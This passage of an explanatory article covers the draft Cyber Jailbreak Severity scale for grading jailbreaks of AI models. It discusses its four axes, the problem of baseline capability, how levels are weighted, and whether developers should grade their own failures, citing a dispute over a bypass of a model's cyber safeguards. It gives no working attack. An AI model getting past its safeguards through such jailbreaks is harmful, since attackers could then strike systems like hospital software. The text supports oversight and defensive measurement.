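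Card companies handle such disputes more calmly because everyone knows the limits in advance. A European payment company whose fraud rate is too high for two quarters in a row loses an exemption from stronger checks but can keep taking payments. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to an unwritten limit. A government facing an imminent catastrophe couldn't wait for two quarters of data, but it could publish beforehand what would trigger an emergency order.

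The settlement made some progress towards this. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that developers and officials could at least agree on how serious a failure was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

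Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
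- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. If a jailbreak produced work that would impress a professional hacker, but only for someone very good at manipulating AI models, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

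An assessor can raise the resulting level, for example if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one, but can never lower it. This rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing score and then explaining it away. However, a company can still score the jailbreak too low in the first place, and if it scores capability gain as zero, it doesn't have to explain the rest.

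### The baseline problem returns

A jailbreak's severity rating depends heavily on capability gain. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that uncovers the flaw falls from a severe rating to CJS-0 once every security scanner can detect the flaw.

An attacker's existing tools also include other AI models, so capability gain is a form of marginal risk. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find serious flaws in hospital software. The jailbreak might be rated critical while only one model can do this, and informational once several weaker models can. Hospitals would then be in more danger, even though the rating had fallen.

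The scale would have narrowed the argument in June, but not settled it. Both sides could have tested the remaining question in a few days by giving the same tasks to other models. If weaker models could do everything the Amazon bypass allowed, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If the bypass opened up the model's full cyber abilities, as officials said, it belonged near the top of the scale.

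### Grading failures and counting them

A simple count treats every failure as equally serious. Canada's limit of 30 counterfeits per million notes counts a fake C$5 note the same as a fake C$100 note. Card companies can avoid this by measuring fraud by value. A severity scale could serve a similar purpose for AI, where a harmful answer has no monetary value.

The draft doesn't yet specify how much more serious each level is, and this matters for any comparison. For example, one developer might have 100 low-severity jailbreaks in a year, each counted as one point in the table, while another has a single critical one.

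| Each level is more serious by a factor of | 100 low-severity jailbreaks | One critical jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 125 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

"Several times" could mean any of the three factors. The first developer looks worse if the factor is 3, but the second looks far worse if it is 10. A simple count would always favour the second developer.

Grades can't replace counts because they don't measure how often people have used a technique. A jailbreak that one tester tried once and a jailbreak that criminals used 10,000 times could get the same grade. Discoverability captures some of the difference, since a secret jailbreak scores lower than a public one, but it measures how far a jailbreak could spread rather than how far it has spread.

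Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, makes a related criticism based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic used as a model. For years US government agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores. The scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected computer, and the government has since replaced them with a method that includes such factors. Organisations that prioritise flaws by the predicted chance of exploitation can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

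The newsletter also objects that Anthropic's four criteria leave out which systems a jailbroken model can access. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The omission mattered less in June, when the worry was that strangers would use Fable 5 to attack other people's systems, but it will matter more as companies give models more control over their own systems.

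### Who assigns the grade

Developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but warn that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Companies now have another reason, because a higher score could also lead to a government order.

This is easier for central banks, because whether a note is fake doesn't depend on who examines it, and the police keep their own records. A jailbreak's severity depends on judgements about what attackers could already do, and the company that makes the model usually has the most information about the jailbreak.

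Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests merging it with the security organisation OWASP's broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so the suggestion isn't neutral, but the objection to companies scoring themselves doesn't depend on which alternative is adopted.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a check that developers could adopt sooner. A researcher who disagreed with the grade given to a failure could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its published statistics. This would make it easy to spot a company that regularly downgraded its own failures.

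They also want similar scales for other catastrophic risks. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks lets anyone submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement and publish it once the timing is agreed. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires participants to be accepted and to sign an agreement not to publish without consent. Some secrecy is sensible for weapons, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about the failures that could be deadliest.
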